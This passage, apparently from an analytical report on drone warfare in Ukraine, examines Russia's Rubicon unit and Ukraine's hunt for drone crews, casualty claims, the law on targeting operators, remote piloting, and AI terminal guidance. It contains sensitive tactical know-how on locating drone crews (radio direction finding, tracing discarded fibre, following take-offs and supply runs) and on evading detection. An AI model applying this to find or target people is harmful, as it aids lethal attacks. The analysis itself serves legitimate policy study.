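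The Institute for the Study of War describes the same method on a larger scale in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* of 12 November 2025. Russian forces prepared their advances toward Pokrovsk, Huliaipole and Kupiansk with months of strikes on supply routes and intensive targeting of drone operators and artillery crews. They had several Rubicon detachments near Pokrovsk and took most of the city, but did not break through. FPRI credits Ukrainian reinforcements, including assault regiments, special forces and drone units, with stabilising the front.

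Rubicon's growth has also weakened it. It has lowered its recruitment standards, and every crew it takes from an ordinary regiment leaves that regiment with less reconnaissance and fewer drones. It competes for talent with the 50th "Varyag" Brigade, which wants to grow from 1,300 people to 7,000. Rubicon's former commander now leads that brigade, and about 600 people went with him. Part of Rubicon must now defend occupied territory against Ukrainian medium-range drones, so its hunt for operators does not grow in proportion to its size. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, which the research group Jamestown published in June 2026, adds that a centralised structure gives Ukraine important points to strike.

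### Ukraine's counter-campaign

Ukrainians had attacked Russian drone crews before 2025, but the effort grew when Brovdi took over Ukraine's drone branch that year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests in urgent strategy shift* reports that he made drone operators his main target. It does not quote an order and relies on a Canadian drone expert known as Roy, supported by two Russian military bloggers.

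The bloggers are more convincing witnesses because they were warning their own side. One wrote from his own experience that Ukrainian pressure on supplies had eased and that the Ukrainians were putting all their effort into finding Russian drone positions, which he called "bird houses". He added that they readily used HIMARS, an American-made rocket launcher, against these positions. If he is right, Ukraine was willing to fire scarce rockets at dugouts holding only a few people.

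The best-documented fight between the two hunting forces came in 2026 during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman in the north of the Donetsk region. It lasted from late spring into the autumn. According to Militarnyi's *3rd Army Corps Air Defense Force Russia's Rubicon Unit to Redeploy*, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps noticed Rubicon crews arriving, improved its tracking of airborne drones, looked for their launch sites and struck them. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said it used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found.

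The corps announced on 18 September that Rubicon had withdrawn from the sector. Its spokesman told Farrell (2026), in *Russia pulls elite drone unit from northern Donetsk Oblast*, that this was "probably" because the unit was rapidly losing its combat strength. Biletskyi later said more firmly, in Lohinov's *Biletskyi on "Vivaldi"*, that Rubicon's crews left their positions because of losses. But Rubicon routinely moves its detachments between sectors to follow the Russian command's priorities, so its departure does not prove that it was defeated. The corps's air defence commander also said that ordinary Russian drone units had pulled back farther from the front. That is stronger evidence that hunting drone crews worked, since those units did not routinely move between sectors.

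In November 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian crews much farther behind the front. On 8 November its General Staff announced that Ukrainian forces had hit four drone control posts within a day, three in occupied territory and one in Russia's Bryansk region, according to the Centre for Journalistic Investigations (2026), a Ukrainian outlet. The most valuable was a Rubicon base and control post in Berdiansk, an occupied port on the Sea of Azov. *Hunting the Hunters* (Burdeinaya, 2026) puts the base 107 to 110 kilometres from the fighting. The army's video shows the launch of about four FP-2 drones, each able to carry at least 100 kilograms of explosive, followed by hits on several buildings and a fire.

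Ukraine then struck Rubicon in Berdiansk between two and four times, depending on which reports describe the same strike. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says the Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian logistics became the target*, reports a General Staff announcement on 24 November, and Ukraine's southern command described a strike with heavy casualties on 29 November. On 5 December, Militarnyi's *Russian Rubicon Bases Struck in Berdiansk* (2026) called the latest attack the "second massive strike".

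Independent analysts used the army's video to confirm one location, placing the most recent target at a seaside resort and a hotel about 6 kilometres from the first site, a former children's holiday camp. Rubicon had apparently moved after the first strike, and Ukraine found it again within weeks.

### What the loss figures rest on

The most repeated figure is that a Ukrainian brigade lost 70 per cent of its drone operators to Rubicon in a single week. In the earliest version, published in September 2025 by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, an analyst named Lee said that in one location a brigade had reported losing *up to* 70 per cent. Euromaidan Press repeated the figure on 18 September without "up to" or the reference to one location. The same outlet's *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) repeated it in April 2026 with no source. All three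 reports therefore rest on one analyst's account of what one unnamed brigade reported.

The claim may well be true, but its meaning is unclear. "Losing" an operator could mean that he died, was wounded or had to pull out. The brigade may also have had few operators to lose. FPRI notes that when Ukraine expanded its elite drone regiments, they took many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades. A loss of 70 per cent could be seven operators out of ten or seventy out of a hundred. The week cannot have been typical, because a brigade that lost 70 per cent of its remaining operators every week would have under 3 per cent of its original operators left after three weeks.

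The 93rd Brigade's account came through fewer intermediaries, because the battalion commander spoke to CNN himself. But he listed vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment, and gave no number of dead. Crews often sit some distance from their antennas, so a strike that destroys an antenna may leave the crew alive but unable to fly its drones.

Reports of Russian losses all originate with the Ukrainian military. The 3rd Army Corps reported "significant losses among qualified personnel" during Vivaldi but gave no count. Its commanders claimed a loss ratio of at least seven to one in Ukraine's favour, according to NV's *Biletskyi details Vivaldi gains, signals more Ukrainian successes may follow*, but that ratio covers all troops, not only drone crews.

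The southern command reported more than 30 dead and up to 70 wounded at Berdiansk. NV's *Ukrainian forces hit Rubikon base in Berdiansk, killing over 30 Russian troops* calls these figures preliminary. The command cited intelligence and witnesses, and said that the bodies had been taken to Mariupol. A hundred casualties would be about a fifth of a full detachment, or 2 per cent of Rubicon. The target included a training base for pilots, so some of the dead may have been trainees who had never flown a mission.

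Russian success claims rest largely on video. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* counted the strikes that Rubicon showed in its published footage in 2025:

| Month in 2025 | Strikes in published footage |
|---|---|
| January | 31 |
| June | 1,016 |
| November | 2,246 |

These totals do not separate people from antennas, vehicles or drones shot down in flight, so they cannot show how many operators Rubicon hit. Many of its videos show it intercepting heavy Ukrainian bomber drones, which kills nobody. The rise from January to June may also reflect a decision to publish more. The newspaper could not verify each strike and warns that both sides have reason to exaggerate.

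Rubicon said that in March 2026 it beat its November record by over 40 per cent and hit 5.7 times as many targets as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces in March*. Its staff grew about 3.4 times over roughly the same year. If the claim is accurate, most of the growth in hits came from Rubicon having more people, though hits per member also rose by about two thirds.

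LostArmour, a tracking site run by pro-Russian volunteers, catalogues Rubicon's strikes. A New York Times analysis found 97 per cent of its published entries accurate, but the site leaves out misses and does not publish Russian weapon losses. Ukrainian footage has a similar bias because units upload videos of successful strikes to earn points that they exchange for equipment.

The missing numbers matter for the argument about autonomy, because the pressure on an army depends on how likely it is to lose a crew on each launch. If *p* is that chance and a crew makes *n* launches a week, then

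chance of losing the crew within a week = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a crew launches ten drones a day, or 70 a week. If each launch carries a 0.002 chance of losing the crew, as in the earlier worked example, 13 per cent of crews are lost each week and half are lost within five weeks. For 70 per cent to be lost in a week, the chance per launch would have to be about 0.017.

Few armies could sustain even the 13 per cent for long, so the usual risk is probably below 0.002, unless crews launch far fewer drones than this. At a risk of 0.0005, manual control in that example would cost 2,000 per hit instead of 3,000. The army would then prefer the autonomous drone only if it valued the wrongful harm from each launch at less than 400, instead of 900. Real crews may face a higher or lower risk, but neither side has published the numbers of crews, launches and losses needed to calculate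 it.

### How crews are found

Radio reconnaissance is the best-known way to find a drone crew. RFE/RL reports that Rubicon specialises in it, which helps the unit locate drones and their operators. Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front, according to prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

Direction finders have become small enough for a light drone to carry. LB.ua's *Ukraine develops direction finder to locate electronic warfare systems by radio signal* describes a 200-gram Ukrainian device that shows the pilot a signal's direction and strength over the camera picture. The manufacturer says units have had it since 2025. The manufacturer built the device to find jammers, and it would help find a drone crew only if the crew transmits on the frequencies it covers.

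Vladyslav, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's 71st Jaeger Brigade, described to CNN how his men looked for Rubicon in the forests of the Sumy region. They learned that a Rubicon unit was there by intercepting radio communications and spotting take-off points, but they still had to see its position before they could attack it. They searched for antennas, satellite terminals and dugouts, and struck what they found.

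A drone's take-off also reveals its crew's position. During Vivaldi the 3rd Army Corps used its air defences partly to find crews, presumably by tracing drones back to where they first appeared. Supply runs are another clue, because somebody has to bring drones, batteries, explosives and food to the position, and a force that already watches the roads for vehicles to attack will notice where they stop.

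Fibre-optic drones do not use radio, but they leave their cable behind. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian team found that it could follow the discarded fibres back to the crew that launched the drones, if the crew had not moved. One Russian blogger advised crews to change position more often, but another warned that movement attracts attention and that those who move less live longer. Both dangers are real, because evidence builds up around a crew that stays put, and a crew that moves is exposed to anyone watching from above.

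### What autonomy leaves exposed

A drone that needs no pilot still needs people to carry it forward, arm it and launch it. Using one removes some, but not all, of the clues an enemy can use to find those people.

| What gives the crew away | Remotely controlled drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Command signal | For as long as the pilot steers by radio | None, unless somebody supervises the flight |
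| Discarded optical fibre | If the drone trails a cable | None |
| Radios and satellite terminals for contact with headquarters | Yes | Yes, though the crew may use them less |
| The drone's take-off | Yes | Yes |
| People, vehicles and dugouts visible from the air | For the whole flight and longer | Mainly before and during the launch |
| Supply runs, depots, barracks and training sites | Yes | Yes |

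Berdiansk is an example of the last row. The people there were living, training and storing drones 107 kilometres from the front, not steering FPV drones to it by direct radio. A unit with autonomous drones would also need somewhere to do these things. CNN reported in 2025 that the FP-2 could reach Rubicon command centres at least 20 kilometres behind the front. A year later the same type of drone hit a base five times as far back, so the danger to crews is spreading to places where no control link is in use.

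The size of the teams gives a rough idea of how many people autonomy could remove. According to FPRI's staffing table, the 46 FPV teams in a Rubicon detachment contain 160 people, three or four to a team. Replacing one pilot per team with software would leave 114 people, and replacing a navigator as well would leave 68. Those 46 pilots fill only about a tenth of the detachment's 474 posts, since most of its members do other work, such as reconnaissance, command, repairs and supply.

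Counting only the people whom autonomy removes from danger understates its benefit, because it can also shorten the time that the remaining people spend in danger. A pilot who steers from near the launch site has to stay there until the drone hits or crashes. The crew of an autonomous drone can leave as soon as it is in the air, perhaps before anyone has traced the take-off. If the flight lasts fifteen minutes, a shell fired at the launch site in that time could hit an empty field instead of the crew. But the crew can leave early as long as nobody at the launch site has to steer, so software does not have to choose the target. Software could fly the drone while a person elsewhere approved the attack, or a distant pilot could take over after take-off.

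### Whether the attacks are lawful

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, including drone operators, at any time, even when they are asleep or far from the front. The exceptions are those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and medical and religious personnel who do only that work. Rubicon has a medical station and a deputy commander for religious support, and its medics and chaplains keep this protection even on a base that Ukraine may lawfully bomb. Military technicians who never fly drones and soldiers who only launch autonomous ones have no such protection.

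The hotel and the holiday camp at Berdiansk would normally be civilian buildings. They become lawful targets when troops use them as a base, but the attacker must still take precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

Civilians are a harder case because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian takes a direct part by committing an act that is likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. The act must also cause that harm directly and be done in support of one side against the other. The guidance does not bind states, and some read "direct part" more broadly.

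A civilian who flies an FPV drone into a trench plainly meets all three conditions, and an enemy may attack him during the flight, while he prepares for it and while he travels to and from the position. Unlike a soldier with the same job, who may be attacked even while asleep, he regains his protection once he has gone home, unless he has in effect become a regular fighter for an organised armed group.

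Whether civilians who maintain drones can be lawfully targeted depends on how closely their work is tied to a particular attack. The guidance treats loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack as direct participation, but making or maintaining weapons in general as too remote. By the same reasoning, a civilian who attaches the charge to a drone before a mission becomes a lawful target, while one who repairs airframes in a workshop does not. The workshop is still a lawful target, but the attacker must count the repairer's possible death as civilian harm.

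Autonomy would involve more people whose position is uncertain. An engineer who trains target-recognition software for general use resembles a worker in an arms factory, but one who loads target descriptions into drones for that night's attack is much more like someone attaching the explosive charge to a drone.

The law does little to relieve the pressure on an army whose operators are dying, because the enemy is mostly entitled to kill them. A military pilot who moves from a trench to a city cellar remains a lawful target, but he now has civilian neighbours, and the Protocol requires his own side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in densely populated areas.

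## Ways of protecting the operator while keeping human control

Armies can protect drone pilots without handing their decisions to software, and both sides in Ukraine already do so. They control drones through cables, relay radio signals through other aircraft, steer drones from distant cities and station armed robots in trenches. Step 5 of the argument is that removing the human is the cheapest response to attacks on crews, which is true only if autonomy is cheaper than all of these measures.

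### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to find or jam, because commands and video travel along a thin glass cable that unwinds behind it. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the drone carries a spool and a signal converter in place of a radio, antennas and video transmitter. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn away at the last moment, so the cable preserves more human control than radio does.

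The spool of optical fibre weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries, and the fibre can snag on a tree or snap. In January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and one unit was learning to reach 50. A Chinese firm now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026), though that doesn't prove a drone can fight with one. Faulty drones also endanger the people who deliver them. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

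Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the price of fibre-optic cable rose in early 2026 from $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. A terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, costs about 18,000 hryvnias, or $420.

| Price of fibre per km | Fibre for a 35 km flight | Length at which the fibre costs as much as a Starlink terminal |
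|---|---|---|
| $5 | $175 | 84 km |
| $20 | $700 | 21 km |
| $30 | $1,050 | 14 km |

These figures leave out labour and the satellite subscription, but they explain why Oleksiy Babenko, the director of a drone manufacturer, recommends Starlink for longer distances: "You could even fly it from a café in Kyiv." For those drones, the price rise favours another link that keeps a human in control.

Reports disagree about how common fibre is. In January 2026 an analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that it guided at most 15 per cent of the drones along the front. In May a Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media (2026) wrote that troops were using it less because of the price, but by then Ukraine's defence ministry had allowed contract prices to be adjusted as fibre costs changed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that the army received 374,000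 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and about 344,000 more by April 2026, a pace of roughly a million a year. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The soldier may have been describing his own unit, and the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but the delivery figures make a general decline in the use of fibre unlikely.

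According to Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones*, so many discarded fibre-optic cables now litter the busiest battlefields that troops struggle to tell which one leads back to an active crew. Troops can also trace a cable by sending laser light down it so that it shows up in the dark. According to Militarnyi's *Fiber Optic Hype*, connecting the equipment takes 10 to 15 minutes, the cable must be unbroken, and the search works only at night, when crews with daytime cameras have already left.

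But the crew still has to work within a cable's length of the target, where the enemy can find it by other means.

### Relays and directional antennas

The relay drones that give many crews a clearer radio path also help hide the crews. If the relay circles over friendly territory, the crew can point a directional antenna at it instead of toward the enemy. An enemy who takes bearings on the relay's signal locates the uncrewed relay rather than the crew.

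The attack drone can carry a directional antenna too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones adopt focused antennas to slip by Russian detection* describes antennas on motorised mounts that keep them pointed at the relay as the drone turns. A beam 20 degrees wide, for example, is about 3.5 kilometres across at a distance of 10 kilometres, and receivers outside it pick up a much weaker signal. A Russian military blogger warned that existing detectors would not alert troops to such a drone even if it flew close by.

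A member of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces called the engineering "quite a simple task" and said that Vampire heavy bombers and small Baton attack drones already use these antennas. He gave no numbers or prices. The relay adds the cost of a second aircraft, although that aircraft may also do other work. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes how the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment pairs two of its attack drones with reconnaissance drones that both find targets and relay the signal.

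The enemy can respond by shooting down the relay. *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Hunder, 2026) describes a Reuters reporter's visit to the same regiment, during which an attack drone missed a fuel tanker and a Russian missile hit the reconnaissance drone following the truck. The regiment lost an aircraft but no pilot. As long as the relay survives, the pilot makes the same decisions as before.

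### Flying from another city

Satellite internet lets the pilot work away from the people who launch the drone. Farrell watched a team near the southern front assemble the Zozulia, an attack drone the size of a small car, lift it onto a catapult and shelter in a dugout during the launch. A pilot who could be anywhere in Ukraine then flew it by satellite. The regiment also flies the American-built Hornet, which carries a Starlink terminal and costs about $5,000. These drones attack targets between about 35 and 300 kilometres beyond the front line, and most such missions use Starlink, according to Hunder.

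Pilots of interceptor drones have also moved back. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russian Drones From Miles Away* reports that on 24 March 2026 a former minister announced what he called the first confirmed remote interception of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. A month later, more than ten manufacturers had added remote control to their products, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches new level of air defense to hit targets*.

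Small front-line drones have been slower to adopt long-distance piloting, although their crews face the most danger. Financial Times' *Ukraine's drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* found that it had not yet reached the small quadcopters that soldiers fly from a few kilometres away. But by August 2026 Ukraine's 425th "Skelia" assault regiment was flying cheap FPV drones over Starlink, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026). Five soldiers had spent about two months turning an ordinary Wi-Fi router into a device that connects the drone's camera and flight controller to the internet. The regiment reports more than a hundred successful combat flights and says other units now use the system.

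A hundred flights is very few, since a crew launching ten drones a day would reach that number in ten days. Cost is one obstacle, because a $420 terminal more than doubles the price of a $350 drone that explodes on its first mission, although several drones might share a terminal on the ground. Heavy drones that return spread the cost over many flights. *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet* describes a pilot flying one over the Kharkiv region from an ordinary apartment in western Ukraine.

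The Orion unit says it began looking for ways to hide its pilots when they became Russia's primary target. Skelia's engineers also wanted to get the operator away from the front. Both kept a human pilot, even though they were responding to the danger that is supposed to drive armies toward autonomy.

### When the satellite link fails

Ukrainian forces had considered Starlink almost impossible to jam. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, told Hunder that Ukraine had detected about ten Russian jammers, each able to disrupt the link over roughly 20 square kilometres. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would cross an area that size, about 5 kilometres wide, in two minutes. But Russia puts the jammers near towns and military sites, so a pilot may lose the picture just as the target comes into view, which gives armies a reason to buy terminal guidance.

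Powerful jammers are also easy to find. The 422nd Regiment has helped destroy two, one within hours of its detection. A crew commander said his Starlink drones then flew without problems. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that Russia could make these missions harder by building more jammers.

SpaceX can interrupt the link over a much larger area. It had already blocked ordinary terminals from working above about 70 kilometres an hour to stop Russia from using them on drones, but had exempted Ukraine's special military accounts. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that on the night of 14 October 2026 the company restricted those accounts too, without warning and at the request of the White House. Drones lost their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour. SpaceX raised the limit to 160 the next day, but service had not fully recovered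 by 16 October. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps cancelled some missions near Huliaipole.

Losing a remote link can put operators back in danger. DroneXL (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that after Russia lost access to Starlink earlier in the year, its drone operators had to move into the open to set up other communications.

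A general who has seen this happen may well want a weapon that no foreign company can switch off. That is a serious argument for autonomy, and it would apply even if nobody attacked pilots, but it is also an argument for a second communications link. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had long expected this to happen and had systems that did not depend on Starlink.

### Ground robots

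Armed ground robots can replace soldiers in a trench while humans still decide when to fire. In the best-known case, in late 2025, Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days, according to The Cipher Brief. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours, about 22 times in all. If soldiers did the reloading, each trip exposed them to danger, but for much less time than living in the trench would have.

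Holding a position suits remote control because the robot stays in one place, its operators know the ground in front of it, and one operator can take over from another without anyone travelling to the front. Robots also move too slowly to be affected by SpaceX's speed limits. But they still need a working link to their operators, and an enemy who can't reach the operator can destroy the robot with a shell or a drone.

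The account comes from Ukrainian officials, who called the operation a first in modern warfare. It gives no price and does not say how heavily Russia attacked, so we can't tell from it how well robots would hold up against a determined assault. It does establish that machines can replace infantry without being allowed to choose whom to shoot. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov called for a new "Army of Robots" in September 2026, after he had left the defence ministry, and those robots could also have human operators.

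### Fedorov's two stages

In July 2025, Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, described Ukraine's answer to Rubicon in two stages. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* quotes him as saying the mission was to "enable remote operation as much as possible and eventually implement autonomy". He acknowledged that full autonomy might take years, so his plan would first move operators off the battlefield to work remotely, rather than replace them with AI as the article's title suggests.

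Remote piloting, the first stage, removes much of the reason for autonomy, the second. Once the pilot works in Lviv, replacing the pilot with software does not protect the people who carry the drone forward and launch it. In the earlier cost example, autonomy stops being cheaper when wrongful harm reaches 900 per launch, and a safe link lowers that threshold to 483. Remote piloting would also ease the shortage of people, as the Financial Times notes, because fewer pilots would die and the army could use them wherever it needed them. Rubicon is therefore a good reason for the remote piloting in Fedorov's sentence, but a much weaker reason for the autonomy.

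Moving the pilot does not reduce the pressure toward autonomy from jamming or speed, and it gives the link more ways to fail because the signal passes through more equipment.

The first stage may also make the second easier to build. A drone that takes commands from a computer network can take them from a program on that network, and a control room that receives video from hundreds of flights can store it to train target-recognition software. If the operator only presses a button on a laptop, removing that step is a small engineering change. An army could then reach full autonomy without showing that its crews needed it. The public case for autonomy would at least have to change, since "our pilots are dying" would no longer be true of pilots who had moved.

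### Russia puts a human back in control

Russia has meanwhile been adding human control to Shahed drones, which used to fly without it. Most still follow a route programmed before launch and hit fixed coordinates. They need no control link, so there is no radio signal to reveal a pilot's location. Russia must therefore have had reasons other than protecting the operator for changing them.

But in April 2026 Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said operators had repeatedly steered Shaheds in real time toward cars and mobile teams trying to shoot drones down. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026) reports that Russia had also attacked moving trains. Ihnat thought the drones might be using a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals through others nearby to reach an operator in Russia. By October, Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'*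 (2026) described Shahed-type attacks in which cameras and mesh networks allowed precision strikes on Kyiv.

A live human operator is most clearly useful against a moving target. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour is 10 kilometres from its last known position after ten minutes, so fixed coordinates are useless against it. A pilot can follow the car, choose another target if the first has already burned, or fly around a machine-gun team. Russia evidently thinks this justifies adding a camera and a link that Ukraine can try to jam. According to a September 2026 commentary on the Ukrainian site iPress, Russia is also using captured Starlink terminals and building up its own Rassvet satellites.

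The change shows that a live link can be worth having even when the weapon doesn't need one to fly. An army with a safe place for its pilots may therefore keep them for military reasons, even if no rule requires it to. This does not prove that humans will always beat software, because Russia was comparing a human pilot with the old Shahed, which only followed a list of coordinates. Software that could recognise and follow a car might offer some of the same advantages. Human control also did not make the attacks more restrained, since the operators steered the weapon at cars and trains.

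### What distance costs the people nearby

Remote pilots already work among civilians. The Orion pilot works in an apartment, UNITED24 Media reports that operators hunt Shaheds from hotel rooms, and Babenko was only half joking about piloting from a café in Kyiv. The neighbours may not know that they live or work next to a combat post.

Each side already pursues the other's drone crews well behind the front, as at Berdiansk. Schwirtz (2026), in *Ukraina turi slaptą pranašumą prieš Rusiją*, describes Russian drone operators who had gone to bed in a house in occupied southern Ukraine. The Zozulia launch that Hunder watched targeted a base for Russian drone pilots.

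Finding a remote pilot in a city is much harder than finding a crew in a tree line, because no drones take off nearby and the pilot's internet traffic looks much like anyone else's. Russia would probably need an informer, someone's careless use of a phone, or a breach of the control system. But once it knows the address, it can attack that building with a Shahed that has a camera and is steered remotely by a pilot. In April 2026 a drone hit Beskrestnov's home, and when asked about the attack, Ihnat would not rule anything out.

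An army can reduce the danger to civilians by putting its pilots in a guarded building away from homes, but that building is easier to identify, and a single strike could kill many pilots. Spreading pilots through ordinary apartments protects them better but puts their neighbours at greater risk. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian pilots now down Shaheds thousands of kilometers away* (2026), Fedorov offers working from abroad as an option for interceptor pilots, but this could draw the host country into the war.

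These risks belong in any comparison with autonomy. If the army in the earlier example counted the danger to its pilots' neighbours as 100 per launch, the limit on wrongful harm would rise from 483 to 650. Autonomous drones would remove only part of that danger, because the units that use them also need people and bases in the rear.

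## Which decisions have passed to machines in fielded drones

In the war in Ukraine, software now does much of the flying and a growing share of the aiming, but people still choose nearly all the targets. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a report by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, describes military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. Exceptions are few, but one killed three people at a petrol station in July 2026.

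### Navigation without satellites

When jamming blocks satellite positioning, a drone can find its position with a camera. An onboard computer compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land in the camera's images with stored satellite pictures, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

Long-range drones depend on this most, because they have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS found that a route usually had more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. People planned the missions, and operators of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, received a 15-to-20-page document setting out each mission minute by minute. Software flew parts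 of the route, and the operator mostly flew the final approach by hand. By June 2026 the ministry was describing onboard computers that take over the final approach too.

Small drones use a cruder method. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance modules, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The pilot switches it on when the drone meets jamming and takes over again once the drone is past it. Neither method affects who chooses the target.

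### Terminal guidance and its success rates

Russian portable jammers typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot loses the video feed just before impact. In combat, guidance software can lock on from about 1 kilometre away, beyond the jammers' reach. The pilot finds the target, confirms it and flips a switch, and the software steers the dive. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, so the drone hits about half a minute after the pilot decides to attack.

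The pilot can sometimes still intervene. With VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections as long as the link holds. WhoWhatWhy describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, in which the operator locked a drone onto an old Lada, let it dive, and took back control just before impact to save the car for the next test. If the link had been jammed, he could not have taken back control, and the drone would have hit the car.

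Bondar's study gives the best-known success rates. The last column of the table is 100 divided by the rate.

| Who or what steers the last stretch | Reported success rate | Drones launched per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV pilots | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Guidance software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

Bondar got these rates from interviews, not a controlled trial. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, though some of those companies sell the modules. She also writes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which doesn't fit the full range of rates. Going from 15 to 75 per cent would be a fivefold gain, while a unit of highly skilled pilots would only about double its rate. "Hit" is also a loose term here, since the software will probably guide the drone into a tank but not necessarily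 into its weak point.

A bigger uncertainty is which drones the percentages include, because Bondar's term, "target engagement success rate", could cover every drone launched or only those that locked on to a target. A module that steers only the last kilometre cannot help drones that crash or lose their link before the pilot sees a target. If 70 to 80 per cent of all launched drones succeed, at most 20 to 30 per cent can be failing before lock-on. In that case terminal guidance solves most of the problem, and an army gains little more by letting software choose targets. But if the interviewees counted only drones that locked on, many others may be failing earlier, and the military case for software target selection is stronger.

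The exact figure hardly matters to a buyer. The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100 in early 2025. A $100 module on a $350 drone with a 15 per cent success rate pays for itself once it raises that rate to a little over 19 per cent. At a 75 per cent success rate, the cost of drones per hit would fall from about $2,300 to $600.

Ukraine's purchases of drones with AI guidance have grown quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. The article calculates that this would increase killing power twelvefold, which looks far too high. If AI guidance makes half of a fleet of fixed size hit three or four times as often, the whole fleet hits 2 to 2.5 times as often.

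In September 2025, The Fourth Law and the manufacturer Vyriy Drone announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal guidance. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most front-line drones to have something similar within six to nine months, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones a month with his company's modules, DroneXL (2026) reports. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to Bondar and Matt Mande's 2026 paper for CSIS, so the company's modules probably aren't in most of them. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons*, counts more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones and says it aims to put AI on every front-line drone.

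Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of A.I. on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front followed in the spring of 2026. His subtitle calls these drones autonomous, but he describes terminal guidance. Russia fields similar drones, and their operators also still pick the target, as Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War explains in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

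### Several drones under one operator

The raid described earlier, in which one pilot controlled five bombers, needs software that can fly a drone while the pilot attends to another. Software from Swarmer, an American start-up, goes further and works out which drone in a small group attacks first and when. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says such groups are routinely used in battle in Ukraine. In March 2025 Bondar had found only small-scale experiments, but she reserved the word "swarm" for drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together. Either the practice spread fast or people are using the word for different things.

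A person can choose every target and leave only the order of attack to software. The order still matters, because the first explosion warns everyone nearby and a civilian may walk into the area before the second. If the operator instead assigns an area and the drones divide up whatever they find there, the software is selecting the targets. Readers cannot tell from a report that a "swarm" attacked a position whether the operator or the software chose the targets.

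Militaries can also use many machines without giving them any decisions. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators steered the machines manually by remote control.

### Software that selects the target

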